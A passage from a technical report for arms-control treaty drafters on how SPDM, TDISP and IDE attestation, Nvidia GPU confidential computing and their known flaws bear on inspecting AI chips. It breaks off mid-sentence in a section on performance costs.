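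SLH-DSA signatures are between 7,856 and 49,856 bytes long, so 72 of the longest would total about 3.6 megabytes. That much data is easy to transmit, but a small security processor may take a long time to compute the signatures.

### Why a listed algorithm may be unavailable

The SPDM standard lists algorithms so that the two sides can refer to them, but a chip can sign with one only if it can perform the calculation and holds a suitable key. An inspectorate can add SM2 to its own software fairly easily, but it cannot add it to the circuits or permanent start-up code of a chip that has already shipped. If the chip supports only P-384 and the verifier accepts only SM2, the verifier gets no usable signature.

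The chip also needs a certificate for the right kind of key. Once the two sides have selected an algorithm, the device offers only the certificate slots whose keys work with it. To sign with SM2, the chip therefore needs an SM2 key, and someone must issue a certificate for that key.

A firmware update might add a new algorithm, and the chip could then generate a new key and sign a certificate for it with its permanent key. But trust in the new key would still depend on the old algorithm. An attacker with a quantum computer able to forge P-384 signatures could certify a false ML-DSA key. The inspectorate could avoid this by recording the new key at a supervised visit before such computers exist. Otherwise the parties would have to wait for chips that are made with post-quantum keys.

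### The first formal analysis

Cremers and colleagues carried out the first substantial security analysis of SPDM. The only earlier public analysis they found was a three-page threat section in a DMTF white paper. SPDM borrows heavily from TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects much of the web's traffic. The results of the extensive research on TLS 1.3 do not carry over to SPDM, however, because SPDM allows more message sequences and handles its message logs differently.

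The formal analysis of SPDM used the Tamarin prover, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol. The user describes the protocol, the attacker and the property that should hold. Tamarin then searches for a proof that the property holds or a sequence of steps that breaks it, though it may run out of memory before finding either. In the SPDM model, the attacker controls the whole network and can read, drop, alter and invent messages.

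The 2023 analysis covered SPDM 1.2.1. It modeled the three ways of setting up a session separately: with certificates, with public keys installed in advance and with pre-shared secret keys. A fourth model covered challenges and measurements. Tamarin proved the main security properties for each model. However, a real device may support all three modes at once, and the separate models could not show what happens if an attacker mixes them.

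### The attack on pre-shared-key mode

In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) combined all the main modes of SPDM 1.2 in a single model. The model has 71 rules for what the parties can do, compared with 22 to 41 in the earlier models and 63 in a Tamarin model of TLS 1.3. Tamarin found an attack on the combination, which they had expected to be secure.

The attacker needs no secret key. It opens a session in certificate mode, where the requester does not have to prove its identity, and finishes the session with the closing message from pre-shared-key mode. The device checks this message with the keys it has just agreed on with the attacker, so the check succeeds. In pre-shared-key mode, a successful check is supposed to prove that the requester knows the pre-shared key, so the device treats the attacker as a trusted partner.

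Cremers and colleagues also ran the attack successfully against libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation, after replacing one function call in the requester's software. A second implementation, written in Rust, had the same flaw. DMTF registered the libspdm flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The entry is probably CVE-2023-31127, but a drafter should confirm the number before citing it. DMTF released a patch about two months after receiving the report.

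An operator could use this attack to pose as the inspectorate without knowing the pre-shared key, which would matter if the chip accepted commands only from the inspectorate. The attack does not let anyone forge the chip's signature or measurements. A device is vulnerable only if it supports both modes, and the inspector can check this in the capability flags in the signed log.

### The fix and what it proved

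The fix is a simple check. The device records how each session began and rejects a closing message from the other mode. DMTF's version 1.4 requires this check for both kinds of closing message. Cremers and colleagues added the fix to their model of version 1.2, and Tamarin then proved four properties:

- The requester can authenticate the device.
- The measurements the requester receives are the ones the device sent.
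- Mutual authentication works in all three modes.
- The handshake secret stays unknown to the attacker in all three modes.

These proofs allow for an attacker who obtains false certificates in the names of honest devices, but the secrecy result for certificate mode assumes that both parties' certificates are genuine.

Cremers and colleagues also identified weaknesses that the fix does not address. The standard gives makers little guidance on designing vendor-defined messages, and a badly designed one could undermine most of the protocol's guarantees. If an agreement used such messages to report location or operation counts, they would need a separate analysis. Devices may also keep a requester's certificate without rechecking its validity, so a chip might continue to accept an inspectorate's certificate after it had expired.

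### What the proofs cover

The 2024 proof applies to SPDM 1.2 with the fix. The flaw affected versions 1.1 to 1.2.1, so an agreement that allows chips with those versions should require that the chips run patched firmware or do not support pre-shared keys.

The proof does not automatically extend to later versions. Version 1.3, which ISO/IEC adopted, added new ways to install keys and messages that notify the requester of events such as a changed measurement. Version 1.4 added post-quantum key exchange and more commands for managing certificates. Any of these could interact unexpectedly with older functions, as the session modes did in version 1.2. The parties could commission a new analysis of the exact version and options they plan to use. The 2024 analysis took three to four person-months, starting from the earlier models, so the cost of a new one would be small for a treaty.

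Even a complete proof would leave some risks, because Tamarin checks a symbolic model that assumes perfect cryptography and does not include the code in the chip. A programming error that lets an attacker overwrite memory, or a random number generator with predictable output, could defeat a protocol that is secure in the model. The proof also assumes that honest devices keep their private keys secret, which is a strong assumption when the operator physically possesses the chips.

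The proof of measurement integrity also covers only who sent a measurement, not whether it is true. A chip that runs forbidden firmware but reports the hash of a permitted release would still satisfy the property that Tamarin proved.

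## How TDISP admits a PCIe device to a confidential virtual machine

An inspector can check a GPU's signed measurements without sending the chip any work. A customer who rents the GPU needs more than these measurements, because the chip will hold the customer's data. The customer's confidential virtual machine, which runs inside a processor's TEE, has to let the GPU read and write its memory. TDISP specifies what must happen before the virtual machine allows this access.

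### The problem with shared buffers

A confidential virtual machine has private memory, which the processor encrypts and prevents the hypervisor from accessing, and shared memory, which both the virtual machine and the hypervisor can access. Without TDISP, the processor treats every device as if the hypervisor controlled it, so devices can access only the shared memory.

To send data to a device, the virtual machine therefore encrypts it and copies it into a shared buffer, where the device picks it up. Results come back the same way. AMD (2023), in a white paper on its TDISP support, calls this bounce buffering and notes that the extra copying can slow the machine down. The method is simple for disks and network cards, because they can store or forward data without decrypting it. A GPU has to compute on the decrypted data, so it needs the key, and its maker has to design a protocol for agreeing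 on one with the virtual machine, as Nvidia did for its Hopper GPUs.

TDISP lets the device use the virtual machine's private memory directly. The device and the virtual machine communicate over two paths, and both need protection. In direct memory access (DMA), the device reads and writes the virtual machine's memory. In memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), the virtual machine controls the device by reading and writing the device's registers, which appear to software as memory addresses. A hypervisor that could redirect those addresses, for example, could intercept the virtual machine's commands and return false results.

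The virtual machine accepts a device interface, which may be a whole device or part of one. Many devices can present several virtual functions, and the hypervisor can assign each to a different virtual machine. A virtual machine may accept several interfaces, but each interface may serve only one virtual machine at a time.

### From the mailbox to the encrypted link

Data Object Exchange (DOE) gives the device a mailbox for SPDM messages. Software writes a message into one register, four bytes at a time, sets a bit to mark it as complete, and reads the response from another register. A short header gives each message's type, so the same mailbox can carry both unencrypted and encrypted SPDM messages. Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA) adapts SPDM to PCIe devices. *Software Enabling for Intel TDX in Support of TEE-I/O* (Intel, 2022) requires a TDISP device to have this mailbox and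 to support CMA with SPDM 1.2.

The TEE security manager (TSM), the trusted component on the host, uses the mailbox to open an SPDM session with the device security manager (DSM), its counterpart in the device. This session protects management messages. Data crosses the PCIe link too fast for software to encrypt, so Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts it in hardware.

IDE needs matching keys in the device and in the root port, which is the processor's end of the connection. The TSM delivers them inside the SPDM session with a protocol called IDE key management. On Intel's processors, the steps are as follows:

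1. The TSM generates a temporary key and writes it to the root port.
2. It sends the same key to the device in a KEY_PROG message.
3. It repeats this for both directions and for each of three sub-streams, which carry writes, read requests and the answers to reads.
4. It sends K_SET_GO to start the device's encryption and, once the device has acknowledged this, starts encryption at the root port.

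The hypervisor passes these messages along but cannot read the keys in them.

IDE then encrypts the contents of each packet with AES-GCM, which also adds a check value. If anyone alters or replays a packet, the check should fail at the receiving end. Intel requires confidentiality for the data but only integrity and replay protection for accompanying details such as memory addresses. Someone who taps the link may therefore see where data is going but can't read it.

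IDE has two types of encrypted stream. A link stream joins two directly connected ports, and Solomon points out that it fails to start if someone has inserted a switch between them. A selective stream can cross switches, which forward its packets but cannot decrypt them. Intel uses only selective streams between the processor and the device, so the virtual machine does not have to trust the switches. This would help an inspector, because the operator owns any switches in the rack.

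Encryption shows which port sent a packet but not which software was behind it, because the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machine share a processor and their packets may leave through the same root port. IDE therefore puts a T bit in a prefix to each packet to separate the TEE's traffic from everything else. *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, 2022) explains that both the device and the host use this bit to control access.

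Before the interface is running, the device must reject any access to its protected registers that has the T bit set. While the interface is running, the device must reject any access to those registers that lacks the T bit or arrives on the wrong stream. The processor lets the device access the virtual machine's private memory only after the virtual machine has accepted the device.

### Unlocked, locked, running and error

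Every interface has its own TDISP state, and the DSM keeps track of it.

| State | What puts the interface in it | What the state allows |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | Starting up, or STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST | The hypervisor can change the settings |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST | The virtual machine can inspect the frozen settings |
| RUN | START_INTERFACE_REQUEST | The interface can exchange private data |
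| ERROR | A forbidden change or a security fault | No exchange of private data until someone stops the interface |

The hypervisor first configures the unlocked interface and assigns its addresses. It then has the TSM prepare a lock request, which specifies the IDE stream the interface must use. The request can also forbid firmware updates while the interface is locked or running. The device replies with a 32-byte nonce.

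In Intel's sequence, the virtual machine receives the device's certificates and measurements only after the interface is locked. If the virtual machine checked an unlocked interface, the hypervisor could change the settings between the check and the first use.

Locking freezes the base address registers, which set the memory addresses where the device's own registers appear. It also covers device-specific registers that control memory mapping, caching or DMA. Solomon adds that the physical function, through which the host manages the whole device, must not be able to weaken the protection of its virtual functions.

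If the device passes the virtual machine's check, the virtual machine has the TSM send the start request, which must contain the nonce from the lock reply. The request will fail if the hypervisor has stopped the interface during the check, changed a setting and locked it again, because the device will have issued a new nonce.

"Frozen" means that any change sends the interface into ERROR. This happens, for example, if the hypervisor rewrites a base address register, turns off the interface's access to memory or resets the function. A failure of the IDE stream has the same effect. Only STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST can take the interface out of ERROR, and it returns the interface to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. The device must clear the virtual machine's data before anyone else can use the interface, and the virtual machine must repeat all its checks before using it again.

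The hypervisor can also stop a working interface at any time. Intel's *TEE-IO Device Guide* (2023) notes that TDISP does not require protection against denial of service. An operator could therefore interrupt an inspection by stopping the interface, just as it could by breaking an SPDM session.

### The device interface report

Before it starts the interface, the virtual machine requests a report of the frozen settings with GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT. The report has the following contents.

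| Part of the report | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Interface information | Whether the lock forbids firmware updates, whether DMA requests carry process identifiers, and whether the device may use the host's address-translation and page-request services |
| Interrupt control | The settings for the device's interrupts, the signals it sends to get the processor's attention |
| Notification and hint controls | The settings of two optional PCIe functions, lightweight notifications and processing hints |
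| Memory ranges | The number of register ranges and, for each, its first page, its length and its attributes |
| Device-specific information | Anything else the maker chooses to include, preceded by its length |

The memory ranges are the most important thing for the virtual machine to check. It compares them with the addresses the hypervisor has given it and accepts each page only if they match. This check reveals whether the hypervisor has mapped some of the supposed device addresses to its own memory.

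The entry on firmware updates would be more useful to an inspector. If it shows that the lock forbids updates, the firmware should stay the same until someone stops the interface. If updates are allowed, the inspector needs new measurements after each one. The device-specific part could hold more facts about the chip, but the manufacturer decides what goes in it.

The report contains no standard field for a firmware hash or the device's identity. The virtual machine gets these from SPDM's measurements and certificates.

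### Who trusts whom

At first, the virtual machine trusts only the processor and the TSM. On Intel's processors, the TSM consists of a protected software module and a small helper virtual machine. On AMD's, it is firmware on a separate security processor within the chip.

A virtual machine that accepts an interface has to trust the device's entire DSM, even if it uses only one virtual function. A flaw in the DSM could expose the data of every virtual machine on that device.

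The hypervisor is not trusted, although it carries nearly all the messages. It assigns devices, allocates memory and passes the certificates and measurements to the virtual machine. The TSM stores a hash of the device information when the session begins. The virtual machine hashes its own copy and has the TSM compare the two hashes, so any alteration by the hypervisor causes a mismatch.

A similar check protects commands from the virtual machine. On Intel's processors, the virtual machine first notifies the TSM of the message it is about to send, then passes the message to the hypervisor for delivery. The hypervisor must have the TSM encrypt the message, which the TSM does only if the message matches the earlier notice. The hypervisor can withhold the encrypted message but cannot substitute its own command.

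Intel gives the virtual machine four questions to settle before it accepts an interface:

- Are the device's identity and measurements acceptable?
- Does the TSM have a secure SPDM session with the DSM, and is the device in that session the one whose identity the virtual machine received?
- Did the TSM set all the IDE keys for the stream?
- Did the hypervisor configure and map the interface as expected?

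To answer the first question, the virtual machine must apply its own policy, such as a list of acceptable root certificates and firmware hashes. The TSM can provide the answers to the second and third, but the fourth also requires the interface report. Intel adds that the virtual machine should verify the device's driver, unless the check on its operating system already covers it. Even if the GPU is genuine, the driver could send the customer's results somewhere else.

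### What a remote party learns beyond SPDM

SPDM identifies a chip but doesn't show whether that chip is doing the customer's work. TDISP ties the chip to a particular virtual machine through keys that only the TSM and the device hold. A verifier that trusts the virtual machine can tell that data the virtual machine sends to its GPU reaches the chip that presented its certificates over SPDM. An inspectorate with its own program in the virtual machine could then run a test calculation and know which chip performed it.

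TDISP also makes it harder to swap firmware between checks. If the lock forbids updates and the interface stays in RUN, the device should not change its firmware. To load different firmware, the operator would have to stop the interface, which the virtual machine would detect. This protection depends on the DSM enforcing the rule, and it doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the device through a bug in the running firmware, which requires no update.

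The evidence covers only the accepted interface. If the operator divides a GPU into two virtual functions, the first could serve the inspected virtual machine while the second runs undeclared work, and the report on the first would not describe the second. A chip used only with ordinary virtual machines never has to leave CONFIG_UNLOCKED, so TDISP produces no evidence of what that chip is doing. An agreement would have to require confidential virtual machines on every declared chip.

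TDISP doesn't show where the device is either. A selective IDE stream can pass through several switches, and neither IDE nor TDISP measures cable length.

### Getting the results to an outside verifier

TDISP has no message addressed to an outside verifier, so the virtual machine has to pass the results on. In the IETF's terms, it would act as the lead attester for the devices it uses. Confidential virtual machines can already obtain a signed attestation report about themselves from the processor, and on Intel and AMD processors this report has room for 64 bytes of the virtual machine's choice. An inspector could use that space as follows:

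1. The inspector sends a nonce to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine collects the device's certificates, measurements and interface report.
3. It hashes them together with the nonce and has the processor include the result in the signed attestation report.
4. The inspector checks the processor's signature and the hash of the virtual machine's software, then the evidence about the device.

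The device sends the interface report to the TSM inside their SPDM session without signing it. Both ends of the session hold the same keys, so an outsider cannot verify afterwards that the report came from the device. The inspector has to trust the TSM and the virtual machine to have passed it on unaltered. The inspectorate must therefore have written or examined the virtual machine's software, and the processor must be sound as well as the GPU. If the two chips come from different makers, the inspector has to trust both makers.

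The device's measurements may also be out of date. In Intel's 2022 sequence, the TSM's helper collects them when the SPDM session starts, and the hypervisor keeps them until the virtual machine needs them. The inspector's nonce proves that the processor's report is new but doesn't show when the device was last measured. Intel's device guide provides for collecting the device information again later. For stronger evidence, the software would have to send the inspector's nonce to the device in a new measurement request and return the signed answer with its full message log.

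The software for this process is still being developed. Intel's 2022 white paper does not cover attestation, although a draft interface specification from Intel (2026) has a section on device attestation. For Linux, Williams (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, planned to start with link encryption, then let virtual machines lock and accept devices, then set up private DMA and MMIO. He left device attestation for a later phase. In a Linux patch for AMD processors, Kardashevskiy collects an interface's TDISP status and a hash of its report in one data structure, and plans to make the structure available to ordinary programs. Such a program could forward it to an inspector, but a treaty would still need a common format for the structure.

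### Three flaws in IDE

On 9 December 2025, Intel, AMD and PCI-SIG disclosed three flaws that four Intel employees had found in the IDE specification itself. A product could therefore follow the specification and still be vulnerable. *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such disclosures, warns that attackers could get a receiver to accept stale or incorrect data. They would not need to break the encryption, because the flaws concern the order and timing of packets.

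The Forbidden IDE Reordering vulnerability lets an attacker on the link move a read request ahead of an earlier write. If the virtual machine writes a new value to the device and then reads it back, the attacker can deliver the read first. The device then returns the old value, and the packets still pass their checks.

Completion Timeout Redirection involves the tags that match answers to read requests. If an answer takes too long, the requester gives up and may reuse the tag for a new request. A late answer to the old request can then be mistaken for the answer to the new one. According to AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025), data could reach the wrong security context this way, putting its confidentiality and integrity at risk.

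Delayed Posted Redirection can occur when a device moves from one virtual machine to another. If the two ends do not clear old packets and change the keys properly, a write left over from the first virtual machine may take effect in the second.

| Flaw | CVE number | Intel's and AMD's rating | Highest other rating found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden IDE Reordering | CVE-2025-9612 | 1.8, Low | 5.1, Medium |
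| Completion Timeout Redirection | CVE-2025-9613 | 1.8, Low | 6.5, Medium |
| Delayed Posted Redirection | CVE-2025-9614 | 1.8, Low | 6.5, Medium |

The ratings are out of 10. Of the higher ones, the 5.1 comes from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which added it to the official record, CERT/CC's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), and noted no known exploitation at the time. The other two appear in *CVE-2025-9613*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, and in CVELogic's commercial database, *pcisig pci_express_integrity_and_data_encryption CVE Vulnerabilities (3)*.

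Part of the gap comes from using two versions of the scoring system. On the older version, which CISA used, Intel (2025) rates each flaw at 3.0. For the reordering flaw, the rest of the gap comes from assumptions about the attacker. Intel assumes a difficult attack that needs high privileges on the machine, while CISA assumes an easy one that needs none. Both expect only limited harm to confidentiality and integrity. Needing high privileges is a barrier for an outsider attacking a cloud provider, but the operator of an inspected data centre already has them, along with physical access to the link. The low score is therefore little reassurance for a treaty drafter. The Hacker News (2025) reported that PCI-SIG warned an attacker could "breach isolation between trusted execution environments" on systems with IDE and TDISP.

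PCI-SIG has drafted a change notice, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", which will become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the PCIe specification. Manufacturers can also apply it to existing version 5 systems. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a new mechanism, IDE Escort, that prevents the forbidden reordering. The Intel document attributes the other two flaws to gaps in TDISP. Updated guidance for implementers addresses these gaps.

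Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores as affected, and AMD says its EPYC 9005 series may be affected. CERT/CC lists Nvidia as not affected, but has no status for many of the other companies it notified, including Alibaba, Amazon, ByteDance and Google. CERT/CC expects both firmware and hardware updates, so a firmware update may not be enough for some installed machines.

The three flaws weaken the protection of data after the virtual machine has accepted the device, which could affect an inspectorate's test calculation. None of them lets an operator forge the device's signature or its SPDM measurements. An inspector who relies on TDISP would need to check that both the processor and the device have the corrections, and the device's firmware hash covers only the device.

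## What Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs implement

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and has kept it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. The hardware often supports more features than Nvidia's released software uses. A treaty drafter therefore needs to know a GPU's model, driver, firmware and server type.

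### Hopper: SPDM without TDISP

A Hopper GPU needs a suitable processor beside it to work in confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, specify one with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, the two makers' technologies for confidential virtual machines. A session then goes roughly as follows:

1. An administrator turns on the GPU's confidential mode and resets the chip.
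2. The GPU checks its firmware and starts it.
3. Nvidia's driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, opens an SPDM session with the GPU.
4. A verifier asks for the GPU's signed report and checks it.
5. If the report passes, the user marks the GPU as ready and can run programs on it.
6. The GPU clears its state before the virtual machine shuts down.

Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs them from Nvidia's patents, talks and code and from original experiments. The chip's identity is based on a private key that Nvidia burns into fuses during manufacture. When the GPU boots, several small processors inside it start one after another, and each checks Nvidia's signature on the next one's firmware before letting it run. This process, called secure boot, prevents unsigned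 firmware from running on the chip.

When the GPU starts, it also measures certain security fuses and derives a second key, the attestation key, from the measurements. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the reports. This resembles SPDM's alias model, with the fused key as the permanent key.

The requester in the SPDM session is the driver's kernel module, which runs with the operating system's full privileges. The responder is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The two sides use their shared secret to derive 44 keys, 32 for the engines that copy data in and out and 12 for the GSP and another security processor.

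These keys protect the data that passes through shared buffers. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the encrypted data from the buffer, checks it and decrypts it into a protected region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. A firewall blocks the host from reading that region directly.

Hopper does all this without TDISP or IDE. It has no locked state and produces no interface report, so the evidence doesn't cover the hypervisor's settings. The session keys tie the virtual machine to one GPU, but the driver does what the TSM would do under TDISP. An inspector who runs a test calculation on an H100 therefore also has to trust the driver.

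Nvidia also leaves data in the GPU's own memory unencrypted while the chip is working. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside, because Nvidia considers this highly impractical. A cloud customer may accept that exclusion, but a government that owns thousands of the chips could sacrifice a few in a laboratory to attempt the attack.

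### The signed report

A Hopper report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also contains a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier needs five certificates to check the report's signature. The GPU supplies the two that belong to the individual chip, and the driver supplies the other three, including Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier replaces that root with its own copy. It then compares the measurements with reference files that Nvidia publishes.

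The attestation report also shows whether the GPU is in developer mode. In this mode the GPU still encrypts its traffic but leaves its performance counters readable so that programmers can tune their code. According to Nvidia's release notes for *Trusted Computing Solutions* (2025), a GPU started in this mode fails attestation. Full confidential mode switches the counters off because they could reveal what the chip is doing. This protects the customer's secrets, but a treaty inspector might want to read those counters.

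### What the "driver" measurement covers

A verifier uses the driver version in the report to fetch a reference file for that driver, then compares the GPU's measurements with it. A match does not show that the server runs Nvidia's unmodified driver, because the GPU measures its own firmware and configuration, not the driver, which runs on the server's main processor.

The "driver" reference values are probably named for how Nvidia distributes that firmware. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP's first-stage firmware comes as a binary file within the kernel module's source code, and that the driver installs the main GSP firmware as a separate file. The kernel module sends the firmware to the GPU at each start. If so, the values describe the firmware that belongs to a driver release, not the kernel module that runs on the CPU.

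Experiments by Gu and colleagues fit this reading. They changed the kernel module to record its own messages and keys, and an H100 in confidential mode still opened a session with it and ran their programs. The GPU evidently does not reject a modified module, although this alone does not prove that a report requested through one would pass verification. Nvidia's verification procedure also allows for a driver that supplies false data, which is why the verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate.

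Evidence about the kernel module has to come from the CPU side. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect the operating system in the confidential virtual machine to check its drivers' signatures, and the CPU can attest to the software the virtual machine started with. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a verification service that evaluates the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements.

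An inspector who receives only the GPU's half of the evidence learns about the chip and its firmware, but not about the driver. The operator could have rewritten the driver's kernel module to falsify anything the driver reports, such as how busy the chip has been. An agreement that relied on such figures would also have to require the CPU's evidence, and somebody would have to confirm that the measured software includes the right module.

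### What independent researchers found on the H100

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University published their study in July 2025 and presented it at a machine-learning systems conference the following year as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and gave one GPU at a time to a confidential virtual machine. The kernel module was the only open-source component, so they added their own logging to it. They also substituted a modified encryption library to see which keys Nvidia's closed software used.

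Gu and colleagues tested the firewall with a program acting as a malicious host. It read all 16 megabytes of the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time, on one H100 in normal mode and another in confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 reads still returned a non-zero value. The researchers could not tell what those 1,042 registers do, because Nvidia does not document them, and called on the company to explain why the registers remain visible.

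They also found several leaks in the shared buffers:

- The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GSP, but not the headers around them. A header can reveal with high accuracy which type of command the driver is sending.
- A table in shared memory lists the addresses of all these messages, and its first entry is its own address. A hostile hypervisor can therefore find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address.
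- Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, in a sample of 4,394. Someone timing the messages might infer something about their contents.
- One of the GPU's security processors can decrypt but not encrypt, so its completion signals to the driver travel unprotected, and the host could alter them.

None of this let the researchers read the protected data, forge a report or extract a key. They reported everything to Nvidia's security team before publication. The more serious problem for an inspector is that the researchers had to guess at much of the design. They could not establish how the last security processor receives its firmware, and Nvidia's patents and a company presentation differ on which processor produces the attestation report. To confirm the design, an inspectorate would need documents that only Nvidia can supply.

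### Protected PCIe

Gu and colleagues could assign only one GPU to each virtual machine, which is too few for the largest AI models. Nvidia's solution for Hopper is a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives a single confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. The mode's general release requires driver series 570 or later and firmware 1.7.0 or later. The August 2025 release notes raise the firmware minimum to 1.8.0 and limit the mode to air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips.

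In this mode, the GPUs still exchange data with the processor through encrypted shared buffers, but the traffic between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection, is unencrypted. Nvidia left it unencrypted to improve performance. Gu and colleagues point out that someone who can tap the links or the switches may be able to read or alter this traffic.

Because the switches handle unencrypted data, the virtual machine has to check them too. Attestation in this mode covers the configuration of the GPUs and switches and confirms that they are in Protected PCIe mode. Nvidia provides a separate verifier program for this mode. An inspector would have to check 12 devices in each server, or 108 for 72 GPUs in nine servers. Even if all 12 devices in a server passed, the inspector could not detect a tap on the wires between them, because a tap doesn't change the devices at either end.

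Protected PCIe does not support key rotation, so an operator has to restart the virtual machine to get new encryption keys. This is a problem for long computations, because if a copy engine uses up all the values of its encryption counter, transfers fail and the application crashes.

Firmware updates may also be hard to reverse. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrades from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported. This would help an agreement that set a minimum version, provided that the chip itself blocks the older firmware.

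### Blackwell: what the hardware can do and what the software turns on

Unlike Hopper GPUs, Blackwell GPUs have circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic and for using TDISP and IDE. Encrypted NVLink traffic runs at close to full speed, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that TDISP and IDE also need support from the processor, and that any PCIe switch between it and the GPU must pass IDE traffic through.

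Nvidia has released NVLink encryption in stages. The August 2025 release, with driver 580.65.06 and firmware 1.2.0, supported the B200 in confidential mode but allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, a limit Nvidia called temporary. A user later confirmed in the forum thread that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver series 590. Nvidia's *supported platforms* page now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

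Nvidia's 2026 post on performance covers servers with up to eight B200 or the newer B300 GPUs and encrypted NVLink. Its tests used driver 595.71.05, which Nvidia (2026) dates to 28 April 2026.

TDISP is further behind. The 2025 white paper is inconsistent, presenting TDISP in one passage as an option for anyone with a compatible processor and "supported firmware and driver releases" and in another as a future feature. The release notes from the same month list only shared buffers for Blackwell. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested eight B200s with driver 595.71.05 and also found only shared buffers in use. They describe TDISP as dependent on hardware and driver support that was not yet shipping for their system.

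With the tested software, an inspector could not obtain a locked interface or an interface report from a B200, even though the chip has the circuits for both. Nvidia released a newer driver, version 595.91.07, on 3 August 2026, so treaty drafters should check the current release notes before ruling out TDISP.

Support also varies within the Blackwell generation. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the DGX Spark, a small computer with a Blackwell GPU, has no confidential mode, but this limit is specific to its chip and does not apply to the large GB200 systems. Yet Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, still classed the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 as "expected" on 21 October 2026. These racks are the closest real match to the inspector's rack of 72, since each combines 72 Blackwell GPUs with 36 Nvidia Grace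 processors.

Support for these racks is expected to come through Confidential Bare Metal, a new arrangement announced that same day. The customer rents whole machines and runs all the software on them, including the host operating system. Nvidia's documentation places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary and the customer's host software and administrators inside it. This suits an AI company that wants protection from the owner of the machines it rents. In an inspection, however, that company may be the party whose chips the inspector is checking, and evidence that depends on its host software would be weak.

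### Vera Rubin

Nvidia launched Rubin at the CES trade show in 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start offering it in the second half of the year. Nvidia promotes the platform as the first trusted execution environment to span a whole rack. It claims that the Vera Rubin NVL72 has a single security domain containing 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them.

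If the rack works as Nvidia describes, an inspector's program could run inside one protected environment covering all 72 GPUs, instead of nine separate groups of eight. The inspector would also need to trust only one chip maker, because Nvidia supplies both the CPUs and the GPUs. But a flaw or back door from Nvidia could affect the evidence from both.

For now, these are Nvidia's own claims about Rubin, a new product. Nvidia's product page names no driver or firmware version for confidential computing on Rubin and doesn't mention TDISP. On 21 October 2026, Super Protocol listed the NVL72 and two eight-GPU Rubin systems as expected rather than available.

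| Platform | Status in late 2026 | Data between processor and GPU | Data between GPUs | GPUs protected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Released | Encrypted shared buffers | Unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode | Up to 8 |
| B200 | Released | Encrypted shared buffers; circuits for TDISP present but unused in mid-2026 tests | Encrypted NVLink | Up to 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Expected | No published details on TDISP | Protected, according to Nvidia | 72, according to Nvidia |

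### What confidential mode costs

An agreement that required confidential virtual machines on every declared chip would slow those chips down. The best measurements so far come from Khan and colleagues, who work at Confidential.ai and so presumably have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but their method is careful. They ran each job twice on one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s, keeping the same disks and GPUs and changing only the GPUs' confidential mode and the processors' TDX protection.

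In the table, the rows for inference (running a trained model) show the loss of output per second, and the rows for training show the extra time per step.

| Job | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Inference with patched software, ten combinations of input and output length | 1 | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Inference with patched software, long answers | 4 | 1.5% |
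| The same | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Inference with patched software, short answers | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training in 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 11–13% |
| Training in 8-bit arithmetic | 8 | 24% |

The calculations themselves run at nearly full speed. Khan and colleagues trace the cost to two kinds of communication. The first is the handover of work, since every job that the processor gives the GPU now crosses an encrypted command channel. A handover took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of 12.25. In one test, the software made about 185 handovers for each step of generating text:

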